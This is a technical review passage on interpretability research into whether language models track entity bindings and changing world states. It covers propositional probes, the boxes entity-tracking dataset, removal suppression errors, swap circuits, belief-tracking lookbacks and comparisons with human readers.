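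Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, read the words separately and then work out which ones belong together. Their method builds on an idea that Feng and Steinhardt proposed in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023). A model gives each pair in a text an abstract label, or binding ID, and stores it with both the name and the attribute. To answer a question about Alice, it looks for the country with Alice's label. In symbols, the activations for the $k$-th name $E_k$ and attribute $A_k$ are

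$$Z_{E_k} = f_E(E_k) + b_E(k), \qquad Z_{A_k} = f_A(A_k) + b_A(k).$$

The $f$ vectors represent the words, and the $b$ vectors, called binding vectors, represent the labels. If this is right, swapping the binding vectors of Alice and Bob should make the model answer that Alice lives in Peru, and it does. If researchers instead swap the complete activations for "Laos" and "Peru", the model still places Alice in Laos, because the labels have moved with the words.

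Propositional probes turn this into a way of reading facts. Feng and colleagues applied them to Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions:

1. **Read the words.** One probe looks for names, another for countries, another for jobs and another for foods. For each word, the probe stores the average activation at layer 20 when the text contains that word, minus the average over all words of the same type. It picks the word with the highest dot product at each token, or nothing if every score is below a threshold.
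2. **Measure which words belong together.** For every pair of tokens, compute a similarity that depends only on their binding vectors.
3. **Look up the owner.** For each country, job and food, choose the name with the highest similarity. "Laos" and "Alice" then become the fact that Alice lives in Laos.

Finding the right similarity is the hard part, because a name's binding vector need not resemble the binding vector of its country. Feng and colleagues first erased the labels in a text about two people by moving both names' binding vectors to their midpoint, and did the same for the countries. The model could then only guess who lived where, and gave the right answers a probability of about 50%. Next they pushed the names' activations apart along a direction $x$ and the countries' activations apart along a direction $y$. If $x$ and $y$ correspond to matching labels, the probability of the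 right answers, $F(x, y)$, should rise. The matrix of second derivatives,

$$H = \nabla_x \nabla_y F(x, y),$$

shows which pairs of directions have this effect. They kept the 50 strongest of its 5,120 dimensions and computed the similarity within those.

This procedure finds directions that the model uses to answer questions, which a probe trained on labelled pairs may not do. In texts with three people, swapping activations within these 50 dimensions exchanged the right pairs, even though the procedure had used only two-person texts to find the dimensions. Another method, which searched directly for dimensions that made such swaps work in two-person texts, failed to exchange the second and third people in three-person texts.

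#### From templates to stories and Spanish

Feng and colleagues trained the word probes only on template sentences such as "Carol lives in Italy." Each text stated two people's countries, jobs and favourite foods. For the harder tests, GPT-3.5 rewrote the same facts as short stories and then translated the stories into Spanish. In one story, Carol's country appears as a picturesque countryside with orchards of apple trees.

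For comparison, the model was asked a direct question about each fact and allowed only answers of the right type. The Jaccard index is the number of facts in both the decoded and the true set, divided by the number in either.

| Test text | Probes: all six facts right | Questions: all six facts right | Probes: Jaccard index | Questions: Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
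| Short stories | 55% | 93% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Most of the lost accuracy comes from misidentifying words rather than from joining them. On the short stories, the probes found exactly the right names in 99% of texts, the right countries in 92%, the right jobs in 88% and the right foods in 85%. If these errors were independent, all four would be right in only 68% of texts, even before any joining. For the Spanish stories the figure would be 35%, mainly because the food probe was right in only 58% of texts.

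The binding similarity is still essential. When 50 random dimensions replaced it, the Jaccard index on the templates fell from 0.99 to 0.33, the same score as assigning every attribute to one person. With that assignment, the probes propose six facts and get three right. The true and proposed sets together contain nine distinct facts, so the index is 3/9.

Feng and colleagues also found that the decoded facts often stayed correct in settings where the model tended to answer wrongly. The activations need not contain information that the output lacks, since a trained decoder may simply make better use of the same evidence than the model's rule of choosing the top answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes a similar gap in Pythia models, where a probe could often decode the correct pairing on questions that the model got wrong. It then compared the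 probe with decoders that were given only the model's scores for the candidate answers. On a sample of errors from late in training, the comparison did not support the idea that the activations held more information than those scores.

One of the method's three other limits is the number of people. In texts about three people, the similarity did not clearly separate the second person from the third, even though the swaps had worked. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), a study of nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, may explain part of this. It reports that models find a paired word by its place in the order of pairs, but that this becomes unreliable in the middle of longer lists. The models then also rely on other mechanisms, including one based on the paired words themselves. Evidence from texts about two people may therefore give too simple a picture.

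The probes are also limited because they infer the relation from the type of word. A country always means "lives in", so they could not distinguish where Alice lives from where Alice was born. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) suggests that models represent the difference. It used several templates and more natural paraphrases, and found a small set of directions that encode both which entity a word belongs to and which relation connects them, like the row and column of a table.

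Finally, nothing changes in these stories, so while the probes show that a model can represent who has which attribute, they do not test whether it can update that representation.

### When a model keeps only what its goal requires

A probe for the complete state can fail because the model's task doesn't require it. Suppose a model only has to report how many objects are in each of three boxes. It could store three counts without storing where each object is. Those counts would be enough to report the totals, but not to update them after "Move the key to box 2", because the model would have no record of which box the key had been in.

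Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, make this idea precise with the theory of state abstraction from reinforcement learning. An abstraction $\phi$ treats some different states as the same. How much it can merge depends on what it has to preserve. To preserve the value of every action, for example, it must satisfy

$$\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2) \Rightarrow Q^*(s_1, a) = Q^*(s_2, a) \text{ for every action } a,$$

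where $Q^*(s, a)$ is the total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting perfectly afterwards.

They designed a planning task called RePlace to tell such abstractions apart. In one example, five containers stand in a row and hold a car and a key, a creature and a letter, a beer, a coat, and a crown. The agent is at the second container. Its goal is to put the beer with the coat and to end up holding the key and the letter. It can move one step, take an object from the container beside it or put one there. These are four levels of detail at which a model could represent the situation:

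| What the representation preserves | What it contains in the example |
|---|---|
| Everything | Every object's location now and in the goal, the agent's position and the containers' names |
| The effect of every action | The same without the names |
| The value of every action | The agent's position, what it holds, what is within reach, the next object and the containers still to visit |
| The best next action | Take the letter, which is within reach |

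Li, Cao and Cheung trained two-layer probes on the vector from which the model predicts its next action. They report a recovery rate, which is 0 for random guessing and 100% for a perfect probe. These are the results for Mistral-7B, which solved 2% of the tasks when it had only two examples in the prompt and 92% after fine-tuning:

| Fact | Needed for | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
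| Containers' names | Complete state only | 18% | 18% |
| Current location of each object | Effect of actions | 8% | 9% |
| Agent's position | Value of actions | 59% | 99% |
| Objects within reach | Value of actions | 54% | 95% |
| Containers still to visit | Value of actions | 10% | 59% |
| Next object to take or put down | Best next action | 32% | 83% |
| Direction of that object | Best next action | 46% | 92% |

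Fine-tuning made the model far better at the task and made the facts relevant to the goal much easier to read with a probe, but other facts became hardly any easier to read. A researcher who had probed only for the location of every object would have concluded that the model represented almost nothing about its surroundings.

In a further test, Li, Cao and Cheung changed the task so that colours mattered. The agent could paint objects, but only in a colour they did not already have. The recovery rate for whether a nearby object lacked a given colour rose from 0% to 38%, while the rate for the colours themselves stayed below 2%. The researchers also trained a model on plans with random detours to see whether more exploration would produce a more general representation, but it did not.

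The missing facts are still in the network, however. In a fine-tuned Llama-2-13B, another probe read an object's location with a recovery rate of 96% from the vectors at the words that mention the object. Those vectors cannot reflect events that come later in the text, so the probe may be reading the starting locations, which stay correct for every object that the agent has not moved. The model can still attend to those tokens when a location is needed. The main experiment shows that the model does not copy all of this information to the point where it chooses an action.

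This weakens negative results from probes that read a single vector, but it does not turn them into evidence for a world model. A representation of "take the letter" is useful for one step of one plan. It cannot be used to predict what would happen if the agent did something else, so it fails the stricter standard of changing according to the update rule. Li, Cao and Cheung did not edit the activations either, so they did not establish that the model acts on the facts their probes found.

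They also apply the argument to Othello, where they say the legal moves reveal most of the board. A model that needed only the legal moves might then appear to represent the whole position. Othello-GPT gives this some support, since it represents squares less strongly when they do not affect the next move. But probes read nearly all the squares correctly, including many that make no difference to the next move, so the model keeps more information than it needs for that move.

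For Alchemy, the framework suggests testing whether a model tracks only which beakers are empty, and not the colours and amounts of their contents, since emptiness alone often determines whether an instruction makes sense. This would fit the successful edits and the probe's frequent prediction of "empty", but BART's near-random choice of next instructions counts against even this limited tracking.

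### Small changes to a conversation

The texts so far state their facts rather plainly, but in conversation people often imply them. If somebody asks whether you left oranges in the garage and you reply that you left the watermelons there, you imply that the oranges are somewhere else. In *PRAGWORLD*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models follow such conversations when a few words change.

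They took conversations between two people from existing datasets and made seven kinds of change:

- negating a verb, so that "he didn't" becomes "he did"
- replacing one object with another
- swapping two objects
- changing a number
- changing "all" to "some"
- changing "and" to "or"
- adding an odd detail, such as a birthday cake that changes colour when people clap

Some changes reverse the answer to a yes-or-no question about the conversation, and others leave it the same. Vashistha and colleagues count a model as robust on a question only if it answers correctly for the original conversation and for every altered version. These are some of the results on the conversations they altered by hand:

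| Model | Original | Altered | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 79% | 74% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 72% | 49% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71% | 71% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 69% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 49% | 49% | 14% |

The other two columns suggest that the robust scores may be low because some conversations were hard for the models. Vashistha and colleagues instead interpret the low scores as a sign that the models' internal world models are brittle. But the altered conversations were hardly more difficult than the originals, and with 98 original questions, even the five-point drop for Phi-3.5-mini could be chance. Each original has about four altered versions, so a model that was right 74% to 79% of the time, with independent errors, would get a whole group right only about 24% of the time. Phi-3.5-mini got 49% of the groups right, so its mistakes were concentrated in certain conversations,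 as one would expect if some were hard for it.

The models also didn't just stick to their original answers. GPT-3.5 was right on 72% of the changes that should reverse the answer and 69% of those that should not. A strong preference for one answer was a bigger problem for some models. Llama-3.2-3B was right on 99% of the questions whose answer was "no" but only 17% of those whose answer was "yes", so it must have said "no" to almost everything.

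Fine-tuning on a larger set of generated conversations raised robust accuracy from 49% to 59% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 20% to 49% for Llama-3.2-3B. On separate questions about people and objects as a conversation progressed, Llama-3.1-8B was right 85% of the time before fine-tuning, and GPT-3.5 was right 86% of the time. All ten models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do.

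Vashistha and colleagues also switched off the feed-forward step in one layer of Phi-3.5-mini at a time. Accuracy fell when they did this to layer 2, 9 or 16, but rose for seven other layers, which they call harmful. This shows which layers affect the answers, but nobody decoded the facts of the conversation from those layers, so it is unclear whether the model represented the facts incorrectly or represented them correctly but misused them.

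Conversation also makes the labels less certain. If "All grapefruits are in the playroom" becomes "Some grapefruits are in the playroom", Vashistha and colleagues take the new sentence to mean that not all of them are there. Most listeners would agree, but the sentence would be literally true even if every grapefruit were in the playroom. A model that answers according to the literal meaning may be marked wrong even if it has represented the conversation correctly.

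## Whether models keep a running state as an English text unfolds

The altered conversations in PRAGWORLD show whether a model reaches the right answer, but they leave open when it works the answer out. It could do so while reading, or only once it reaches the question. Here is a text for which the two methods differ:

> The book is in Box 1 and the cup is in Box 2. Move the book from Box 1 to Box 3. Put the key into Box 1. Box 1 contains the

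A model with a running state would update the objects' locations after every sentence. By the third full stop, it would represent the book in Box 3, the cup in Box 2 and the key in Box 1. To answer the question, it would only have to select the relevant fact. A model that relies on retrieval would keep a separate record of each sentence. When "Box 1" appears again, it would gather the records about Box 1, work out that the book has left and the key has arrived, and answer "key".

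Both methods can give the right answer, but only a running state changes as the update rule says. They also predict different results:

| | Running state | Retrieval at the question |
|---|---|---|
| Before the question | A probe can read every object's location | A probe can read single events but not their combined effect |
| After the question names a box | Every location is still readable | Only the contents of the named box are readable |
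| Typical errors | A missed event spoils all later answers about that object, and the answers agree with each other | Events in other boxes interfere, or events count in the wrong order, so answers can contradict each other |

### The boxes dataset and the effect of code

Much of the evidence comes from Kim and Schuster's boxes dataset. Each scenario describes seven boxes and then lists 12 random operations. There is one question about each box at the start and after every operation, which makes 7 × 13 = 91 questions per scenario.

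To guard against guessing, Kim and Schuster chose objects that have no usual box. In the basic version, they also left out instructions that empty a whole box, because after such an instruction a model could ignore everything that came before. Another version uses different words in the prompt's worked examples and in the test, so that a car moves between boxes in one and a furby moves between containers in the other. The baseline is also strong, because it guesses only among objects that have appeared in the same clause as the box.

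GPT-3 and Google's Flan-T5 mostly repeated the starting description. A GPT-3.5 model consistently beat the baseline, and after seven operations on a box it still listed the exact contents more than 25% of the time. Using different words in the examples and the test made little difference. But when the text included instructions such as "Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 2", accuracy fell towards the baseline as the number of operations grew.

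T5, a smaller model, was almost perfect on the basic version after fine-tuning. When Kim and Schuster fine-tuned and tested it on texts with "move the contents" instructions, nearly all of its mistakes were on questions that depended on those instructions. A model that relies on retrieval should have trouble with these questions, because the sentence that moves an object into Box 2 does not name the object. But such instructions might also just be harder to learn, so the mistakes are only weak evidence that T5 relies on retrieval.

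Unlike GPT-3, the GPT-3.5 models had trained on a lot of code. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* tested whether this mattered by comparing models with versions further trained on code. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and a DeepSeek model clearly improved at tracking the contents of boxes affected by at least one operation. The smallest Llama 2 model and a Gemma model improved only a little. Further training on mathematics brought no consistent benefit, though some of the mathematical datasets were far smaller than the code datasets. Training on code may help because predicting code often requires knowing the current values of variables, but we cannot tell from these scores how the models find their answers.

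### Finding an object when nothing changes

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for the method inside Llama-7B, using a version of the task without operations. The text lists seven facts such as "The apple is in Box F" and ends with "Box F contains the". They replaced the outputs of single attention heads with outputs from a different text to see which heads the answer depended on. They found 72 heads that work in four stages:

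1. At the first mention of "F", heads gather information about the phrase it belongs to.
2. At the "F" in the question, heads attend to the first "F" and copy the position of that phrase in the list.
3. At the final "the", heads collect this position from the "F" in the question.
4. Other heads at "the" use the position to attend to the word "apple", which raises its probability as the next word.

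These heads pass along the object's position in the list, and the model retrieves the word "apple" only at the end. When the outputs of all other heads were replaced by their averages, the model was still right 66% of the time, the same as the full model, compared with 14% by chance.

Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised accuracy on this static task from 66% to 82%. But on the original boxes task, the same fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 4.3% to 5.9% on questions about boxes that at least one operation had affected. Being good at finding an object is therefore not enough to track changes.

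### Probes for every box and for one box

Tang and colleagues studied what happens when the boxes' contents do change. They tested whether a model builds up a state of all the boxes as the text unfolds or gathers information about one box once the question names it. They also tested whether, at the last word of the question, the model applies the relevant operations one after another in successive layers or combines them in parallel.

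The CodeLlama-13B probes described earlier tested the first pair by reading the vector at the last word of "Box 1 contains the". Local probes, which detect only objects in the box named in the question, came close to 90% accuracy. Global probes, which predict the box that holds each object, stayed below 30%, compared with about 12% for chance. Mention probes accurately predicted whether an object had appeared in the text. The vector therefore contains information about objects in other boxes, but little about which boxes they are in. The results for Llama-3.1-70B were similar.

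The high local score is limited evidence of a running state, because the model is about to write the contents of Box 1 and would need to represent them at that point however it worked them out. The low global score is the evidence against a running state.

To test the second pair of hypotheses, Tang and colleagues trained probes to read the earlier contents of the box in the question. Suppose Box 1 held a book, then a book and a key, and finally only a key. If the model applied the operations in order, the oldest contents should be easiest to read in an early layer and the newest in a later one. They found no such order. The probes could read the earlier contents in roughly the same layers as the final contents, but less accurately, as one would expect if the probes were picking up the overlap between the earlier and final contents.

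The small models trained on permutations combined events over successive layers, but these larger models may not need to, because box instructions name the objects they affect.

### Whether the state could be somewhere else

A low global score at one word does not rule out a state spread over several words. For example, the model might store the book's new location at "Box 3" in the sentence that moves the book, and the cup's location at the first mention of Box 2. The complete state would then exist before the question, but no single vector would contain it.

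Tang and colleagues checked some of these possibilities. Probes on the other words of the question and on the full stop after the last operation did worse than probes on the final "the". They also trained probes at the box number in each operation to read everything that box contained at that point. In CodeLlama-13B, these probes identified only 29% of the objects in the box, and 13% of their predictions were correct. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 51% and 15%. At the final "the", CodeLlama's local probes scored 63% and 57%.

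However, these probes read only the last layer, which Tang and colleagues chose because the last layers had worked best at the end of the question. At a box number in the middle of the text, the last layer mainly has to predict the next token, which may be a full stop, so a state held in the middle layers could have faded by the last layer. They also tested for a running record of which objects the text had put in boxes or removed. At each box number, probes could read the latest operation but did little better than chance on the accumulated record.

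These tests used only linear probes, so they could also have missed a state stored as matching binding vectors. Running propositional probes after every operation would be a better test of whether the model updates those vectors.

The models' performance also limits what the probes can show. Without worked examples in the prompt, CodeLlama-13B gave the complete contents of a non-empty box only 13% of the time after one operation on it and 29% after two, though it got the first object right in 84% to 91% of texts with a single removal or addition. Llama-3.1-70B was right 29% of the time after one operation, but 91% when the prompt contained two worked examples. The state probes used prompts without examples, so they did not test the larger model at its best.

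The results are therefore good evidence that these models do not keep a simple list of every object's location at the end of the text, but weaker evidence that they keep no running state at all. The results also fit Liu's bAbI results, where decoders located objects reliably only when the decoders did the tracking themselves.

### A removal that applies to every box

Stronger evidence comes from the errors we would expect from a particular kind of retrieval. Tang and colleagues found that the model handles an added object much as it handles one in the original description, by connecting the object with a box and looking it up later. After "Remove the key from Box 1", the model instead marks the word "key" as removed. When it reaches the question, it tends to raise the scores of all the objects in the text, but it raises the marked object's score less, so other objects end up with higher scores.

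The mark applies even when the question is about another box. Tang and colleagues compared texts with and without a removal sentence. They found that a removed object fell in the ranking whether or not it had been in the box in the question, though it fell further if it had been.

They then looked for the mark with probes that classified each pair of object and box as present, removed or never together. The probes could read the mark at both the object's name and the box number in the removal sentence, more accurately at the box number. But only erasing it at the object's name made the model treat the removed object as present again, so the model used the mark there and not the information at the box number.

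This shortcut works in the original dataset because no two boxes contain the same kind of object. It should fail on the following text:

> A key is in Box 1, and a key and a book are in Box 3. Remove the key from Box 1. Box 3 contains the

The right answer is the key and the book. A model with an accurate running state would change only Box 1, but a model that suppresses the word "key" everywhere would answer only "book". Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three such cases. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object:

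| Case | Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object | The text above | 56% | 27% |
| The instruction names the wrong box | The key is in Box 3. Remove the key from Box 1. Box 3 contains the | 84% | 49% |
| The object comes back | Remove the key from Box 1. Put the key into Box 3. Box 3 contains the | 62% | 1% |

The first case is the clearest. In the second, even a person might assume the writer meant Box 3. CodeLlama also often lists only some of a box's contents when nothing has been removed, so suppression may not explain all of its 56%. But erasing the mark at the best layer restored the missing object in 73% of CodeLlama's first-case failures and 74% of Llama's, which is good evidence that suppression caused most of them.

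The third case shows that suppression explains only part of the behavior. Llama-3.1-70B almost always accounted for the object's return, so it must have some way for a later addition to override an earlier removal. In CodeLlama, erasing the mark fixed only 24% of these failures, perhaps because the model must also track the order of the two operations.

### Swaps that do not name the objects

If models retrieve because the instructions name the objects, instructions that don't name them might encourage models to keep a running state. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) tests this with swaps in two Gemma and two Llama models. In one example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The model is told that the items in boxes R and S are swapped, and must then say what is in Box R.

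Oh and Demberg copied activations between pairs of prompts that differed in one detail, to trace how information reached the answer. Information about which boxes had swapped contents passed through the swap sentence, while information about the sock went directly from its original mention to the end of the prompt. They conclude that the model keeps the original pairs and stores the swap as a kind of redirection, so when the question names Box R, the model retrieves the original contents of Box S, the sock.

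In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer correctly 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads of the same size. In another test, copying only the attention patterns of one group of these heads from a prompt with the boxes in a different order strongly raised the score of the rabbit, which was in the corresponding place in the original prompt. When the other prompt had new objects but the same order of boxes, the score of that prompt's answer hardly rose. These heads therefore select a place in the text rather than an object.

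This is fairly good evidence for retrieval, but it doesn't rule out every kind of running state. The model could update a list of pointers right after the swap, so that Box R pointed to where "sock" was first mentioned, and still retrieve the word from there. Oh and Demberg found that copying activations at the end of the prompt had more effect than copying them at the end of the swap sentence. But the answer has to reach the end of the prompt under either method, so that comparison alone cannot settle the question. Their results held with more boxes and with a second, irrelevant swap. A harder test would swap the same box several times, because the model would have to combine the redirections.

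### Looking back for what a character believes

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) explains in more detail how a model can store information before the question appears. In the paper's stories, two people each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither can see what the other is doing, so the right answer to "What does Bob believe the cup contains?" is "unknown".

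In a mechanism called a *lookback*, the model makes two copies of a reference, such as "the second character". One copy, the address, is stored beside information that may be needed later, called the payload. The other, the pointer, goes to the place in the text where the model needs that information. Attention matches the pointer with the address and brings the payload to that place.

If the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, Llama-3-70B-Instruct finds the answer in four steps:

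1. In layers 20 to 34, the vectors at "Carla" and "cup" record that these are the second character and the second container.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the vector at "coffee" contains both of these labels, along with the label "second drink".
3. At the end of the prompt, the model matches the character and container in the question with the labels at "coffee" and retrieves "second drink", which it represents there in layers 34 to 52.
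4. Between layers 52 and 56, it uses that label to fetch the word "coffee".

One experiment shows particularly well that the model retrieves a drink's place in the story before it retrieves the word for the drink. The researchers ran a second story with the characters and containers in reverse order and with new drinks, and the model answered "tea", the first drink in that story. They then copied the vector at the end of this prompt into the original run. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they copied it in layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but not the answer to either prompt. The results were consistent across 80 pairs of stories.

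The method suits a network that reads from left to right. Working out the answer to every possible question in advance would be wasteful, but storing labels beside the facts makes any fact easy to find later.

In other stories, the text says that Bob can see what Carla is doing. A running state would add the coffee to Bob's beliefs at that point. To see when the model makes the connection, Prakash and colleagues copied activations from a story where Bob could see Carla into one where he could not. Replacing activations only at the sentence about visibility changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and replacing them only at the question and the words after it changed the answer after layer 31. Between these ranges, they had to replace both together. They infer that the model uses another lookback from the question to the sentence about visibility. They are less sure what this lookback retrieves,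 because they cannot distinguish some of the possibilities using stories with only two characters.

The study shows how retrieval can handle what different characters know as well as what boxes contain. But each character fills one container, and nobody empties or refills it, so the model never has to replace an old fact with a new one. Success on these stories therefore does not show that lookbacks can keep a state up to date through a long series of changes.

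### Everyday stories and human readers

Box puzzles are also written in unusual English. In August 2026, Drożdż and Heilbron tested models and people on short stories about somebody tidying a room (*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*). In one, Lila puts a bookmark in a bag, moves it to a drawer and glances out of the window. The question is where the bookmark is now.

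The stories have five levels of complexity, from one object in one place to four objects in four places. Drożdż and Heilbron varied which object the question was about, to separate the effect of complexity from the effect of how recently the text had mentioned the object. In an explicit test, models and people had to name the object's location. In an implicit test, people chose between two options, and the researchers checked whether each model gave a correct continuation of the story a higher probability than an incorrect one.

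The 48 participants had up to 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. Participants who scored at least 50% averaged 75.3% accuracy on the explicit test and 79.3% on the implicit one. Accuracy on the explicit test fell from 87.2% at the simplest level to 65.0% at the fourth, the hardest they took. How recently the object had appeared made no significant difference.

Accuracy on the implicit test rose from 53.5% for the Pythia model with 70 million parameters to 89.6% for the one with 12 billion. Drożdż and Heilbron report that the Pythia models reached human-level accuracy at 410 million parameters. Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) were close to perfect at every level. Instruction tuning greatly improved the OLMo 2 models on the explicit test but not on the implicit one. The tuning seems to have helped them answer questions more than follow the stories.

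Models might have relied on common associations, such as keys being in boxes, so a control test replaced the objects with invented words or with unlikely things such as a volcano or happiness. Accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the original scores.

The study shows that small models can do more than the boxes dataset suggested, but it does not show that they keep a running state. In the published examples, each move names the object and its destination, so a model can tell where an object is by finding the last sentence that places it somewhere. Listing everything in a box may require many such sentences.

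The implicit test can be even easier. In the incorrect continuation of several examples, someone takes the object from a container the story has never mentioned. If a photo has gone into a bag, a model could reject "picked up the photo from the drawer" just because the story hasn't mentioned a drawer. A general preference for repeating words could therefore raise the score, even when the objects are invented.

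The comparison with people also depends on the test conditions, because a transformer can attend to every word of the story as it answers, while the time limits make the task partly a test of people's memory. Kim and Schuster had suggested that a fair comparison on the boxes task would let people reread the text after learning which box the question was about.

Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that outputs alone cannot identify the method a model uses. Outputs can still be evidence against a method, as the removal errors are, if the story makes the two methods give different answers. Suppose Lila puts a key in a bag in the bedroom and then carries the bag to the kitchen. The last sentence that mentions the key places it in the bedroom, but a reader who tracked the bag knows that the key is in the kitchen.
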